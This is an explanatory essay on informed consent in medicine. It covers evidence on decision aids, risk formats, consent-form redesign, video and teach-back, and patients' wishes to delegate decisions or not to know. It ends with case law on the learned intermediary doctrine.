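The knowledge score is the percentage of factual questions about the options that a person answers correctly. On a 20-question test, 11.9 points is a little over two extra correct answers. A person's risk perception is accurate if their estimate of an outcome's likelihood matches the evidence. The ratio of 1.94 is relative, so the number of people who benefit depends on how many had an accurate perception under usual care. If 30 per cent did, about 58 per cent would with an aid.

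The match between choices and values is the most important of these outcomes and the hardest to measure. Researchers combine a person's knowledge, attitude and choice, according to a 2024 summary from the American Academy of Family Physicians. By this measure, a woman who knows the main facts about breast screening, dislikes the idea and doesn't attend has made an informed choice, while a woman who gladly attends but fails the knowledge test has not. A decision aid could therefore improve the result by teaching facts, even if nobody thought more about their values. Cochrane has only moderate confidence in its finding on this outcome because so few of the 209 trials measured it.

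The comparison probably overstates the benefit of decision aids a little, since "usual care" sometimes meant no information at all. Researchers also measured these outcomes immediately after people used the aid, according to AAFP, so the gains may shrink by the time a patient has to decide.

Decision aids have less effect on what people choose than on what they understand. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Légaré and colleagues, 2017), the previous edition of the review, found that about 14 per cent fewer people chose major elective surgery when they used an aid, though the reduction was statistically significant only when one trial was left out. About 12 per cent fewer men chose the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer. For breast cancer, *Improving Breast Cancer Outcomes by Enhanced Activities in Early Detection and Diagnosis* (2026)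 found that aids more than tripled the odds of being well informed but had no significant effect on whether people went for screening.

Whether demand for surgery falls doesn't by itself show whether a decision aid succeeded. That depends on whether the people who chose surgery were the ones who wanted it once they knew the facts. Cochrane New Zealand's *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare* notes that no trial in the 2024 review measured health outcomes linked to patients' preferences. We therefore don't know whether people who used an aid were more likely to get the results they cared about.

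### How to state a risk

Suppose that 2 in 1,000 people like a certain patient will have a stroke in the next five years, and that a drug lowers this to 1 in 1,000. Her doctor can truthfully tell her that the drug halves her risk. This is the relative reduction:

(2 − 1) ÷ 2 = 50 per cent

The doctor can also truthfully say that if 1,000 people take the drug, one of them will avoid a stroke. This is the absolute reduction:

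0.2 per cent − 0.1 per cent = 0.1 percentage points

Of the other 999 people, 998 would not have had a stroke even without the drug, and one has a stroke despite taking it. "Halves your risk" would also be true of a drug that cut strokes from 400 in 1,000 to 200 in 1,000, sparing 200 people.

The choice of format matters even more when the drug also does harm. If the drug caused serious bleeding in 3 of every 1,000 people who take it, a leaflet could say that it cuts strokes by 50 per cent and causes serious bleeding in only 0.3 per cent of patients. Both figures are correct, but the patient can't compare them. Stated in the same units, the effect on 1,000 people is one fewer stroke and three more serious bleeds. The patient can now weigh the benefit against the harm, and she may still want the drug if she dreads a stroke far more than a bleed.

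Giving people numbers seems to help. The 2009 edition of the Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* looked separately at aids that stated probabilities. About 1.6 times as many people had an accurate idea of the risks after using one. The ratio was 1.8 when researchers measured people's perceptions in numbers, but 1.3 when they measured them qualitatively. Perhaps some people learned the figure without getting much sense of whether it was large or small. The difference could also be chance, since the two confidence intervals overlap slightly.

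### Rewriting the consent form

There is much less evidence about decision aids for people considering joining a trial. *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* (Colombo, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2021) summarised 14 systematic reviews of research consent. The one review of decision aids included only two trials with 290 participants, and was inconclusive about whether the aids improved knowledge. Most researchers have tried to improve the consent form or the conversation around it instead.

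*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 such attempts, all tested in randomised trials, but could pool the results of only 22. Because the trials used different tests, the review expressed each gain in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. Better forms raised understanding by 1.73 standard deviations and longer discussions by 0.53. The 0.30 gain from video and computer presentations was not statistically significant.

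If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 1.73 would mean that the average person with the better form outscored about 96 per cent of people with the ordinary one. The individual trials suggest a much smaller effect. Nishimura and colleagues list percentage scores for 21 comparisons of forms, and the median gain is 3 percentage points. Only 41 per cent of the new forms produced a significant improvement. A few trials found large gains, such as a 1969 experiment in which a shorter form raised hospital employees' scores from 45 to 67 per cent, but 3 points is probably a better guide to the gain from a typical rewrite.

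A more thorough rewrite can do better. *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of a consent form. The first was a 21-page form that the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb had used in a real trial of a stroke drug. The second was a 14-page version with simpler words, shorter sentences, tables of risks and timelines of clinic visits, which a health literacy firm edited further. The third was a 3-page version based on a template proposed by the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration. The researchers randomly gave one of the three forms to each of 334 American adults, who read it online and answered 14 questions without being able to look back at it.

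| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Average score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Correctly named the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Answered correctly about randomisation | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Felt well or very well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |

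Readers of the medium form answered about two more of the 14 questions correctly than readers of the long one. This is a somewhat smaller gain than Lacko and Pappalardo got by redesigning mortgage forms. The short form was no harder to read than the medium one, but its readers scored significantly lower, so plain language can't fully explain the gain. The short form may have left out too much. More of its readers wanted to know about the study's procedures, although they were still a small minority.

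Nearly everyone felt well informed, whichever form they read. Among readers of the long form, 93 per cent felt this way, but only 31 per cent could name the most common risk.

The participants were healthy people imagining they were patients, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance. They also report that the medium form did not increase comprehension among less educated people or people from minorities, the groups that might benefit most from simpler language. Still, the form is easy to copy, and Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson have already put parts of it into their own templates.

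### Does video help?

Three recent randomised trials found that people understood about as much from a video as from text.

*Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension* (Gouda, Glover and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these studies, with 1,535 people who were considering joining a real study of obesity and heart disease at Duke University. Everyone received an 11-page text. Three of the four groups also received a video of about 13 minutes, which was either presented by a doctor, presented by an actor playing a patient, or animated. Between 53 and 62 per cent of each group agreed to join, with no significant difference between groups. Of those who joined, 87.3 per cent of the text-only group got at least five of seven questions right, compared with 83.9 to 87.2 per cent of the video groups. Because so many people did this well with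 only the text, the videos had little room to improve scores. The researchers also didn't test people who declined to join, so they could have missed an effect of the videos on those people's understanding.

*Acceptability and effectiveness of a study information video* (Mwaturura, Simms and colleagues, 2025) compared a video with a printed information sheet among 921 people aged 18 to 24 in Zimbabwe. Both groups averaged 25.4 out of 30, which met the trial's goal of showing that the video was no worse. People given the sheet had some help, because a researcher usually read it aloud, and participants in both groups could ask questions.

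*Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* (Chan, Silberman and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 76 young patients and 99 caregivers at a Toronto children's hospital. Each person watched a video or read a form about a registry that stores medical data for research on juvenile arthritis, then answered 12 true-or-false questions. Both groups got about 90 per cent right on the 11 questions about facts in the material. The twelfth question asked whether they were eligible for the registry themselves, which required applying the criteria to their own case. Only 35 per cent of the video group and 36 per cent of the written group got it right.

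These people did worse than the roughly 50% expected from guessing on a true-or-false question, though a single question is limited evidence. Most of them were ineligible, and many may have assumed that nobody would show them consent material for a study they couldn't join.

Patients and caregivers strongly preferred the video, which took a median of 48 seconds longer. Their preference is a reasonable argument for offering one, especially to people who struggle with reading, but people can prefer an explanation without understanding it better.

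### Talking it through and teach-back

Conversation has generally improved understanding more than video has. In one trial listed by Nishimura and colleagues, cancer patients' average score rose from 66 to 83 per cent when an oncology nurse telephoned them after the usual explanation. Across the six comparisons of longer discussions, the median gain was about 10 percentage points, compared with 3 for new forms. But some of these trials were very small, and the results varied a lot. An extra talk with the doctor enrolling HIV patients raised scores by only 3 points, and replacing individual counselling with a group discussion in India made no difference.

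Longer conversations help only if they deal with what the person has misunderstood. Teach-back is a way to find that out, and it usually goes like this:

1. The doctor explains one part of the decision, such as the main risk.
2. She asks the patient to explain it in his own words, and makes clear that she is checking her explanation, not testing him.
3. If he has misunderstood, she explains it differently instead of repeating herself.
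4. She asks again, and moves on when he has got it right.

The question in step 2 has to be a good one, because patients tend to answer yes to "Do you understand?" As with the woman in the borderline personality study, it helps to ask about the patient's own treatment as well as the meaning of a word. Teach-back would also give doctors like the Leipzig anaesthetists something better to rely on than their impressions.

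Colombo and colleagues describe a 2013 review of six studies, with 1,620 participants, of ways to improve consent to research. Comprehension was highest in the two studies that used teach-back or a related method, teach-to-goal, and lowest in two that changed the reading level of the form. The studies involved different people and different tests, so we can't be sure that teach-back caused the difference. The review also found that more one-to-one time with staff helped most, so some of the benefit of teach-back may come from the extra attention.

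A quiz with feedback is a cheaper alternative. Nishimura and colleagues list a trial with 100 elderly volunteers, some of whom had to retake a quiz, up to three times, if they got anything wrong. The average score rose from 69 to 89 per cent. An earlier review, from 2004, found that scores improved in all five trials of this kind, but warned that researchers may have mistaken rote memorisation for understanding. A fairer test would use new questions, so that people couldn't rely on memorised answers, and ask them to apply what they had learned to their own situation.

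The timing of the test matters too. Nishimura and colleagues count anything measured within a week as immediate knowledge. A good score soon after the explanation doesn't show that a participant will remember six months later that she is free to withdraw. Good recall doesn't guarantee better health either. A patient with diabetes may repeat her insulin instructions perfectly at the clinic and still take the wrong dose at home, so researchers have to measure her blood sugar as well as her recall.

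### Language models as explainers

Having a nurse telephone every patient is expensive, but a language model could have the conversation at any hour. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, propose a way to do this in ordinary treatment. The doctor first discusses the patient's goals and introduces the software. The patient then questions it at home for as long as she likes. The software writes a report of her questions, concerns and any signs of misunderstanding, which the doctor reads before talking to her again and obtaining consent.

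Patients hold back questions they think are trivial because they don't want to waste the doctor's time. Software could make those questions easier to ask, and it can answer in the patient's own language or try another explanation if the first one fails. Unlike a pamphlet, it could also ask patients to explain the operation back.

But Allen and colleagues' case for the idea is philosophical, and their proposal still needs evidence that patients would understand more. In a 2009 trial included in Nishimura and colleagues' review, participants scored 42 per cent when a computerised "agent" explained a consent form and 39 per cent without it. The trial had only 18 participants and long predates today's language models, so it is weak evidence of what current software could achieve.

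Errors are a particular difficulty, and Allen and colleagues list providing consistent, accurate information among the practical challenges. Suppose a form says that a drug can cause bleeding, which is occasionally fatal, and a model simplifies this to "some patients have bleeding". The new sentence is easier to read, and a patient could score full marks on a quiz about it without learning that the bleeding can be fatal. Anyone testing such a system therefore has to check the explanation against the medical facts, as well as measuring readability and quizzing patients.

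Allen and colleagues expect patients to check the model's output against their own knowledge and their doctor's advice, and doctors to look over its explanations. This might catch a bizarre claim but is less likely to catch an omission, because a patient who has never heard of a risk won't notice that it is missing, and a busy doctor may read only the summary.

They also cite research showing that people think they understand something better when they believe that experts understand it and that they have access to those experts. A chatbot that is always available could have the same effect, so patients might feel better informed without knowing any more.

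### What these methods depend on

All these methods need someone who already understands the decision. Whoever writes a decision aid has to know the options and roughly how often each one helps or harms. Emanuel and colleagues could write a clear table of risks because the original form already listed them. In teach-back, the doctor can correct a patient only if she knows the right answer herself. If she is mistaken about a risk, even careful teach-back will pass her mistake on to the patient.

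Decision aids add little time to consultations. According to Cochrane, consultations lasted about 1.5 minutes longer when doctors used an aid during them, and no longer on average when patients had used one beforehand, though the second result comes from only five small trials. Getting hospitals to use the aids is a harder problem. *An online decision aid for patients with prostate cancer* (2026) reports that doctors treating cancers of the urinary system and prostate rarely use them in routine care. *Parental involvement in neonatal decision-making* (2026), a review about parents of newborn babies in hospital, found that staff often hand out aids without a structured explanation or protected time for questions. It describes a more successful scheme that combined a chart of the baby's progress with planned meetings. Mothers became less uncertain and had fewer unrealistic worries, even though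 their babies were initially sicker than those in the comparison group.

Reasoning is harder to improve than knowledge, and researchers have measured it less. A good aid or form can teach people several more facts, but they still have to apply those facts to their own situation and decide what they want. In the Toronto study, families who knew nine-tenths of the facts about the registry mostly failed to work out whether they could join it.

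## May people decline to decide, or decline to know?

Decision aids and teach-back help people who want to make their own decisions. But some patients, including some who understand the options, would rather leave the choice to the doctor, and others don't want to hear the facts. Both are asking for a waiver, meaning they want to give up their right to decide or their right to information. It helps to know how much these patients want to give up before asking whether doctors should accept a waiver.

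### Information, options and the final say

In 2002 the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, asked 2,765 people about different parts of a medical decision. Ninety-six per cent wanted doctors to offer them choices and ask for their opinions. Fifty-two per cent preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor, and 44 per cent preferred to rely on the doctor for medical knowledge instead of looking for it themselves. So at least 48 per cent wanted the doctor to offer them choices and ask for their opinions, and then make the final decision.

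Smaller studies of surgical patients found similar results. *Shared decision making in surgery* describes people with bowel cancer who wanted to be well informed and involved but not to make the final decision. Some breast cancer patients wanted guidance because they distrusted their own ability to decide. They still felt the decision was theirs, because they had discussed it with the surgeon and could have refused.

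In *Do people want to be autonomous patients?* (2007), Deber, Kraetschmer and colleagues studied the roles that patients across Ontario preferred. In related work, Deber separates problem solving, which has right and wrong answers and often needs expertise, from decision making, which also depends on what the patient wants. A patient may sensibly let a surgeon work out whether a tumour is operable, but still want to decide whether a few more months of life are worth the operation.

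### Wording, illness and age

Many surveys use the Control Preferences Scale, which offers five answers. *Shared Decision-Making and Role Preference Among Patients With Schizophrenia in Malaysia* lists them as choosing alone, choosing after seriously considering the doctor's opinion, sharing responsibility with the doctor, letting the doctor choose after seriously considering the patient's opinion, and leaving everything to the doctor. Researchers usually call the first two answers active, the middle one shared and the last two passive.

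The results vary widely. The figures below come from *Patients’ Preference for Participation in Medical Decision-Making*, *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* and *Patients' preferences in therapeutic decision-making in digestive oncology*, the last of which also cites the survey of older bowel cancer patients.

| Patients | Active | Shared | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|
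| 761 patients, mostly Swiss | 15.4% | 62.2% | 22.4% |
| 71 kidney transplant recipients | 48% | 44% | 8% |
| Digestive cancer patients at one centre | 7.9% | 43.0% | 49.1% |
| People over 70 with metastatic bowel cancer | 25% | 23% | 52% |

The Malaysian researchers counted "shared" as autonomous. If the Swiss researchers had done the same, they would have reported that 77.6 per cent, rather than 15.4 per cent, of their patients wanted autonomy.

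Surveys tend to find more deference when they ask people to agree or disagree with a statement. Davies and Parker (2022), in *Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries*, cite a survey of just over 2,000 chronically ill Americans in which 69 per cent agreed that they preferred to leave decisions to their doctor. In *Patient engagement in decision making and associated factors among outpatients*, a survey of 406 Ethiopians, 83.1 per cent agreed that the care provider should make the important decisions, and 87.2 per cent said they would follow advice they disagreed with. Some of this deference may be politeness, since people often agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out.

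*Patient preferences for shared decisions* (Chewning, Bylund and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 115 studies and also found that the results depended on the measure used. In 63 per cent of the studies, most patients preferred to share decisions. This was true of half the studies published before 2000 and 71 per cent of the later ones. Patients may have become keener to take part, but the later studies may also have asked different people different questions.

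Serious illness seems to make many people less keen to decide. In 1992 Degner and Sloan reported that 59 per cent of newly diagnosed cancer patients wanted doctors to choose their treatment, while 64 per cent of the general public thought they would want to choose for themselves if they got cancer. But healthy people may be bad at predicting what they would want. Medical Xpress (2017) reported that 15 per cent of older Americans preferred to leave decisions to doctors, compared with about a quarter of those with four or more chronic conditions.

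But a large English survey found the reverse for cancer. epocrates' *Patient preferences vary widely with clues by age and sex* (2026) summarises answers that 6,098 people aged 50 and over gave in 2016 and 2017. Those with cancer were less likely to defer to doctors than those without it. They were answering general questions, and some may have had years to learn about their disease, unlike Degner and Sloan's patients. People aged 75 and over often wanted doctors to have more control, but less education predicted deference better than anything else the researchers measured. This is a reason for caution, because a patient may defer because nobody has explained the choice in a way she can follow.

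Doctors often misjudge how much say a patient wants in a decision. *Congruence between patients' preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making*, a review of 44 studies, found that on average 60 per cent of patients had the role they wanted, and the others generally wanted a larger one. More people said they preferred a passive role when researchers asked them after the decision rather than before it, perhaps because they were endorsing what had already happened.

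### What the law lets patients hand over

A patient can usually decline to hear about risks. In *Cobbs v. Grant* (1972), the California Supreme Court said that a doctor need not disclose risks to a patient who asks not to hear them. The judges in *Montgomery* agreed, and compared such a patient to someone who ignores the leaflet in a packet of medicine. The patient still decides whether to have the treatment, but with less information.

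Handing over the decision itself is harder. The General Medical Council's guidance, which Davies and Parker quote, does not allow anyone else to decide for an adult who has the capacity to decide. If a patient asks the doctor to decide, the doctor should explain that the patient still needs to understand the options and what the treatment will involve. English law lets people appoint someone they trust to make medical decisions for them, but that person can act only after the patient has lost capacity. So in law, a competent patient who tells her doctor to choose still makes the decision, by agreeing to whatever the doctor proposes.

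Davies and Parker think this informal arrangement serves patients badly. When a doctor has recommended one of two treatments and the patient says "You choose", she may be accepting the recommendation or asking the doctor to take over. She may also misunderstand who has the final say, or never learn that she can ask the doctor to decide. They propose that doctors offer some patients a formal choice, which would work roughly as follows:

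1. The patient decides whether to hand over one particular decision, if she likes with advice from others.
2. The doctor learns what matters to her and chooses the treatment that seems best for her.
3. The patient can take the decision back at any stage, and keeps all her other decisions.

Davies and Parker call the patient's remaining power "conditional" control. They compare the arrangement to appointing someone to handle legal or financial matters. A later part of the law, on financial advisers, covers in more detail what such a person owes in return. A doctor who is in a hurry or prejudiced against a patient might push her into giving up control, so Davies and Parker suggest that a colleague, an ethics board, or a friend or relative of the patient could check the arrangement.

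Some people would rather leave the decision to their family. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* reports that most older Korean and Japanese adults in the studies it reviewed preferred this to deciding alone. But it also found that the decision-makers patients chose often didn't know which treatments the patients wanted.

Therapeutic privilege is a doctor's power to withhold information because disclosing it would seriously harm the patient. A doctor can use it without any request from the patient, so it is much easier to abuse than a waiver. The judges in *Canterbury* had in mind patients who would become too ill or distraught to decide rationally, and suggested that the doctor might then have to tell a close relative instead. The judges in *Montgomery* also kept the privilege, but said that doctors could not use it merely because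 they thought a patient might choose badly. McLellan's fear that diabetic women would ask for caesareans was that kind of reason.

### The right not to know

Barbara, 35, has a family history of breast cancer. At her relatives' urging, she takes a test for a mutation that would give her an 80 per cent risk of the disease. Three days later, depressed by the decisions she might face, she asks her doctor not to tell her the result. Peter, 29, joins a study of mutations linked to Alzheimer's disease because a relative has it, but he declines the researchers' offer to tell him whether he carries one.

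The bioethicist Roberto Andorno uses these cases to defend a right not to know. Article 10 of the Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's 1997 treaty on human rights and biomedicine, gives people a right to know any information collected about their health, but requires doctors to respect a wish not to know it. UNESCO's declaration on the human genome, from the same year, contains a similar provision on genetic tests. France's 2002 law on patients' rights makes an exception to the right not to know when other people are at risk of transmission.

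This right is narrower than a waiver of informed consent. Barbara knew what the test was for and agreed to it, and now declines only the result. To decline it, she needs to know only that the test might reveal a high risk of cancer, which answers the complaint that nobody can refuse information without first knowing what it is.

Genome sequencing makes the right not to know harder to apply, because a laboratory looking for the cause of one illness may find evidence of another. In 2013 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics recommended that laboratories sequencing a patient's genes for any medical reason also check 56 genes linked to serious, mostly treatable conditions, and report dangerous mutations to the patient's doctor whether or not the patient wanted to know. The College thought doctors had a duty to prevent harm, and anyone who objected could refuse the sequencing.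 Critics replied that a patient shouldn't have to give up a diagnosis to avoid unrelated news. In 2014 the College changed its advice so that patients could opt out of the extra checks beforehand.

### Does choosing ignorance respect autonomy?

The philosopher Rosamond Rhodes thinks the right not to know is self-defeating. We let people run their own lives because they can make reasoned choices, she argues, so they can't appeal to that ability to justify avoiding the facts they need to reason well. John Harris and Kirsty Keywood reach a similar conclusion in *Ignorance, Information and Autonomy* (2001), which Dryla (2012) criticises in *Prawo do niewiedzy a autonomia*. Someone who doesn't know that he will probably develop dementia may save for a retirement he can't enjoy and put off having children until it is too late.

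Andorno replies that whether to learn such a thing is a decision about one's own life. Paternalism is wrong because the doctor takes a choice away from the patient, and a doctor who insists on telling Peter would do the same. Andorno adds that the right not to know ultimately protects people from psychological harm, and that patients can best judge what they can bear.

The two sides mean different things by autonomy. Davies and Parker distinguish valuing autonomy as the expression of what a person wants now from valuing it as something to preserve over a lifetime. Andorno's argument relies on the first idea. Harris and Keywood's is more persuasive under the second, especially when the information would give someone more options, as it would for Barbara, who could have extra scans or preventive surgery.

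Even if ignorance leaves Barbara with less control over her future, it doesn't follow that her doctor may force the result on her. A competent adult can refuse an operation that would save her life, so it would be odd if she couldn't refuse to hear a result. Dryla also concludes that autonomy as Harris and Keywood understand it can't be the supreme value of medical ethics. *From a Right to a Preference* (Dive, 2021) takes a more moderate position, treating the wish not to know as one of several things a doctor should consider. This would make the wish easier to override, and a doctor who accidentally revealed the result would presumably be less likely to be sued.

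Suppose Barbara does carry the mutation and has a younger sister, who has about a 50 per cent chance of carrying it too. Harris and Keywood's argument would let the doctor tell Barbara, who could then warn her sister. But it would also let the doctor tell Barbara if she were an only child, so it gives the sister's danger no special weight. Rhodes handles this case better, because she also thinks people owe it to their families to find out.

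Andorno would allow disclosure to relatives in exceptional cases, if it is necessary to avoid serious harm to them and some reasonable treatment or cure is available. The sister's case meets the second condition. The first is less clear, because her family history already gives her a good reason to be tested, whatever Barbara's result. But knowing the exact mutation would make a negative test much more reassuring. It seems right to tell the sister what she needs to know without telling Barbara, if that is possible, although Barbara may guess the result from her sister's behaviour.

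No one has asked the sister whether she wants to know, either. *Critically Rethinking the Right Not to Know* cites Graeme Laurie, who bases the right on psychological privacy as well as autonomy, so that it can protect people who have never expressed a wish. On his view, anyone who wanted to tell the sister would first have to justify doing so, for example by showing that treatment exists. Andorno thinks it goes too far to presume that people who haven't expressed a wish would rather not know. Both would probably allow someone to approach the sister carefully here, because she can do something about the risk.

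Neither argument gives a comfortable answer when the disease is incurable. Suppose a man's father had Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, and the man doesn't want to know whether he will get it. His adult daughter wants a test. If she has inherited the mutation from that side of the family, he must have it too. Andorno's right not to know applies only between a patient and a doctor, so he can ask his doctor not to tell him, but he can't stop his daughter from taking the test or telling him the result.

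### Consent as a limited waiver

Manson and O'Neill, in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics* (2007), argue that all consent is a kind of waiver, whereas the arguments so far treat a waiver as an exception to informed consent. A surgeon who cuts into a stranger commits an assault, because the stranger has a claim against being cut. A patient who consents sets that claim aside for one surgeon and one operation. She keeps her other claims, so the surgeon still may not remove a healthy organ, film her for his own amusement or operate carelessly.

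On this account, the doctor should give the patient the information relevant to the claims she is setting aside, in a way she can follow. He doesn't need to tell her everything he knows. Manson and O'Neill argue that consent can never be fully specific or fully explicit, and that more specific consent isn't always better. Any description of an operation leaves something out, and a person who agrees to an act under one description may not have agreed to it under another. For example, someone may consent to "a blood test" without realising that it will show whether she has HIV. A longer form could mention HIV but would still leave out other things. In a passage quoted in Testing Treatments' *Rethinking informed consent*, Manson and O'Neill hope to see the "juggernaut" of consent requirements "reformed and reduced".

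This explains why agreeing to one procedure doesn't authorise another, though Schloendorff's surgeons seem to have assumed it did. It is less clear how much less doctors would have to disclose. When Martin Salgo let doctors inject fluid into his aorta, he gave up a claim against having a needle put into him. Arguably he also gave up a claim against being exposed to a risk of paralysis, in which case the doctors had to tell him about that risk. If "relevant" covers everything that might make a reasonable patient refuse the waiver, Manson and O'Neill's test comes close to the materiality test that courts already use.

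### What a person must know in order to delegate

The account is more helpful when a patient wants someone else to choose. She then gives up her claim to the final say, within limits, and needs to know enough to understand what she is giving up and what the limits are. Suppose a woman with early breast cancer asks her surgeon to choose between removing the lump, followed by radiotherapy, and removing the whole breast. She doesn't need to know the recurrence rate for each. But it is hard to call her delegation valid unless she knows these things:

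- The decision is hers, and the surgeon will treat her just as well if she keeps it.
- The surgeon may decide to remove the breast.
- The surgeon does or doesn't stand to gain from one of the options.
- She can change her mind until the operation begins, and knows whom to tell.

If a patient thinks she is only letting the surgeon choose between two small operations, she has not agreed to lose a breast. She must also be able to take the decision back, because otherwise her control is only theoretical. Davies and Parker mention that patients may need at least some continuing information to do this, but leave open whether doctors must always provide it. Such information seems hard to do without, since a patient who hears nothing after delegating would have no reason to reconsider.

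The General Medical Council asks for more than this list, because it wants patients to understand all the options even when they ask the doctor to decide. This protects people who would change their minds after hearing the options, but it imposes much of the burden that the patient was trying to escape. A reasonable compromise is to offer the full explanation and let the patient decline it, while insisting on the four points above.

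The surgeon also needs information from the patient. He can compare survival rates without her help, but he has to ask how much she would mind losing a breast or going through weeks of radiotherapy. If she won't discuss even that, he will have to guess, and he may choose what he would want himself.

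## When should an expert be warned instead of the end user?

A surgeon who chooses an operation for a patient has to know its risks, and doctors learn about the risks of drugs and devices partly from the companies that make them. Manufacturers must normally warn the people who use their products. For prescription drugs and many medical devices, however, American law lets them warn the doctor instead. Lawyers call this the learned intermediary doctrine. Justice Groban (2024), in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, a decision of the California Supreme Court, describes how it works:

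1. The manufacturer warns the doctor about any risk that is more than negligible, unless doctors in general already know about it.
2. The doctor weighs the risk against the likely benefit for this patient, using her training and what she knows about his health.
3. She tells him about the material risks and recommends a treatment, and he decides.

When a manufacturer warns the doctor instead of the patient, the patient hears the doctor's judgement rather than the manufacturer's warning. If the manufacturer warned the doctor properly and she said nothing, the patient can sue her but not the manufacturer. If the manufacturer didn't warn her properly, the patient can sue the manufacturer. The doctor needs the patient's informed consent either way.

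The name "learned intermediary" seems to come from Judge McManus's opinion in *Sterling Drug, Inc. v. Cornish* (1966). Judge Wisdom (1974), in *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories*, gave the explanation that later courts quote for why the manufacturer should warn the doctor instead of the patient. Prescription drugs are complex and affect people differently, and the doctor knows "both patient and palliative", while the manufacturer knows only the drug.

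Warning the doctor was also more practical, because pharmacists usually dispensed pills from bulk containers and the manufacturer had no label that would reach the patient. Some judges also feared that patients who read technical warnings on their own would refuse treatment they needed. William Spence used a similar argument to justify not telling Jerry Canterbury about the risk of paralysis. The argument is more reasonable for manufacturers, because the doctor must still tell the patient about the risk.

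### Prescription drugs without a prescriber

Wyeth lost the *Reyes* case, although Wisdom's opinion became the standard defence of the doctrine. In May 1970 a nurse at a public clinic in Mission, Texas, gave eight-month-old Anita Reyes two drops of Wyeth's oral polio vaccine, which contained weakened live virus. About two weeks later Anita developed polio, which left her paralysed from the waist down. Wyeth had enclosed a warning with every vial, and the nurse had read it, but the clinic's nurses did not pass such warnings on to parents. Anita's mother, whose main language was Spanish, had signed a form that released the state from liability and mentioned no danger.

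The government had licensed the vaccine only as a prescription drug, but there was no doctor at the clinic, and nobody considered whether Anita in particular should have it. Judge Wisdom held that Wyeth must have known how such clinics worked, and so should have warned the parents or made sure that the health department did.

He relied on an earlier case about the same company, *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc* (Judge Merrill, 1968). Glynn Davis, a healthy man of 39, took the vaccine at a mass clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana, and was paralysed within a month. Posters urged everyone to "KO Polio". The town had no doctor, so a pharmacist ran the clinic. Wyeth's salesman had told the local medical society about the risk, but nobody told the pharmacist, and he did not read the leaflet in the package.

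Wyeth argued that a risk of less than one in a million was too small to mention. But the Surgeon General had estimated that only 0.9 per million people over 20 would catch paralytic polio naturally in 1962. On these figures, Davis was about as likely to get polio from the vaccine as without it. The comparison is rough because the 0.9 covers a single year and a vaccine can protect someone for longer. Davis also had two young children, whom he might have infected if he caught polio. Both are good reasons to take the vaccine, but he could not weigh them against the risk because nobody had told him about it.

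The medical society had decided that the campaign was good for the public, but that did not mean it was good for Davis. Merrill held that Wyeth could not decide for everyone who came to the clinic, or let the society, its customer, decide for them. Wyeth could have warned people with posters or a form, or required the society to warn them. In the later case *Mazur v. Merck*, a trial judge accepted that a vaccine maker had taken reasonable care by signing a contract that required the federal disease control agency to warn people.

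In June 2026 an Illinois appellate court dealt with the opposite situation, in which doctors made an individual judgement but wrote no prescription. Hospital staff had fed a premature baby cow's-milk formula through a tube, and he died. The court reversed a $60 million verdict against the manufacturer, partly because the trial judge had not applied the learned intermediary doctrine, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Watson v. Mead Johnson & Company, LLC* (2026). Yeary (2026), on a blog that takes the manufacturers' side, says that neonatologists had chosen the formula after considering the baby's age, weight and other illnesses. In *Illinois Appellate Court Extends Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2026), the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory expects a retrial and notes that a related question is before the Connecticut Supreme Court.

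The vaccine and formula cases suggest that judges care less about a product's legal category than about whether a doctor actually considered the patient.

### Patients who choose for themselves

Doctors examine women before prescribing the contraceptive pill, but the women usually make the choice. Carole MacDonald was 26 when she started taking Ortho's pills in 1973. The pill dispenser carried a warning about abnormal blood clotting that could be fatal, and a booklet mentioned clots in the brain, but neither used the word "stroke". Three years later a stroke destroyed about a fifth of her brain tissue. She testified that she would not have taken the pills if she had known about the risk of stroke.

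In *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (Abrams, 1985), the jury found that Ortho had adequately warned MacDonald's gynaecologist about the pill but had not adequately warned MacDonald herself. She would have lost under the usual doctrine, which requires the manufacturer to warn only the doctor, but the Massachusetts court restored the verdict in her favour. It reasoned that healthy women choose the pill from several kinds of contraceptive and then see the doctor only once a year, so they have few chances to ask questions and may forget what the doctor told them. Ortho could easily warn them in writing, and federal rules already required it to.

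The verdict also shows why a warning written for one reader may fail another. A gynaecologist who reads about clots in the brain will think of a stroke, but a patient may not.

The dissenting judge objected that doctors must still decide whether the pill suits each patient, and noted that nearly every other court had applied the ordinary rule to the pill. He was right that doctors have a role, such as identifying women who shouldn't take it. But if a woman can safely take the pill, whether she chooses it or another contraceptive depends largely on what she wants. In Deber's terms, the doctor does the problem solving and the patient makes the decision, so each needs a warning.

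The New Jersey Supreme Court went further in a case about Norplant, a contraceptive that doctors implanted in the upper arm. Women who sued said that Wyeth had advertised it on television and in magazines without mentioning that removal could be painful and leave scars. Justice O'Hern (1999), in *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc*, held that a company that advertises a prescription drug to patients must also warn them properly. He thought that such advertising undermined nearly every reason for the doctrine. Drug companies had spent $1.3 billion on consumer advertising in 1998, so they could hardly claim that they were unable to reach patients.

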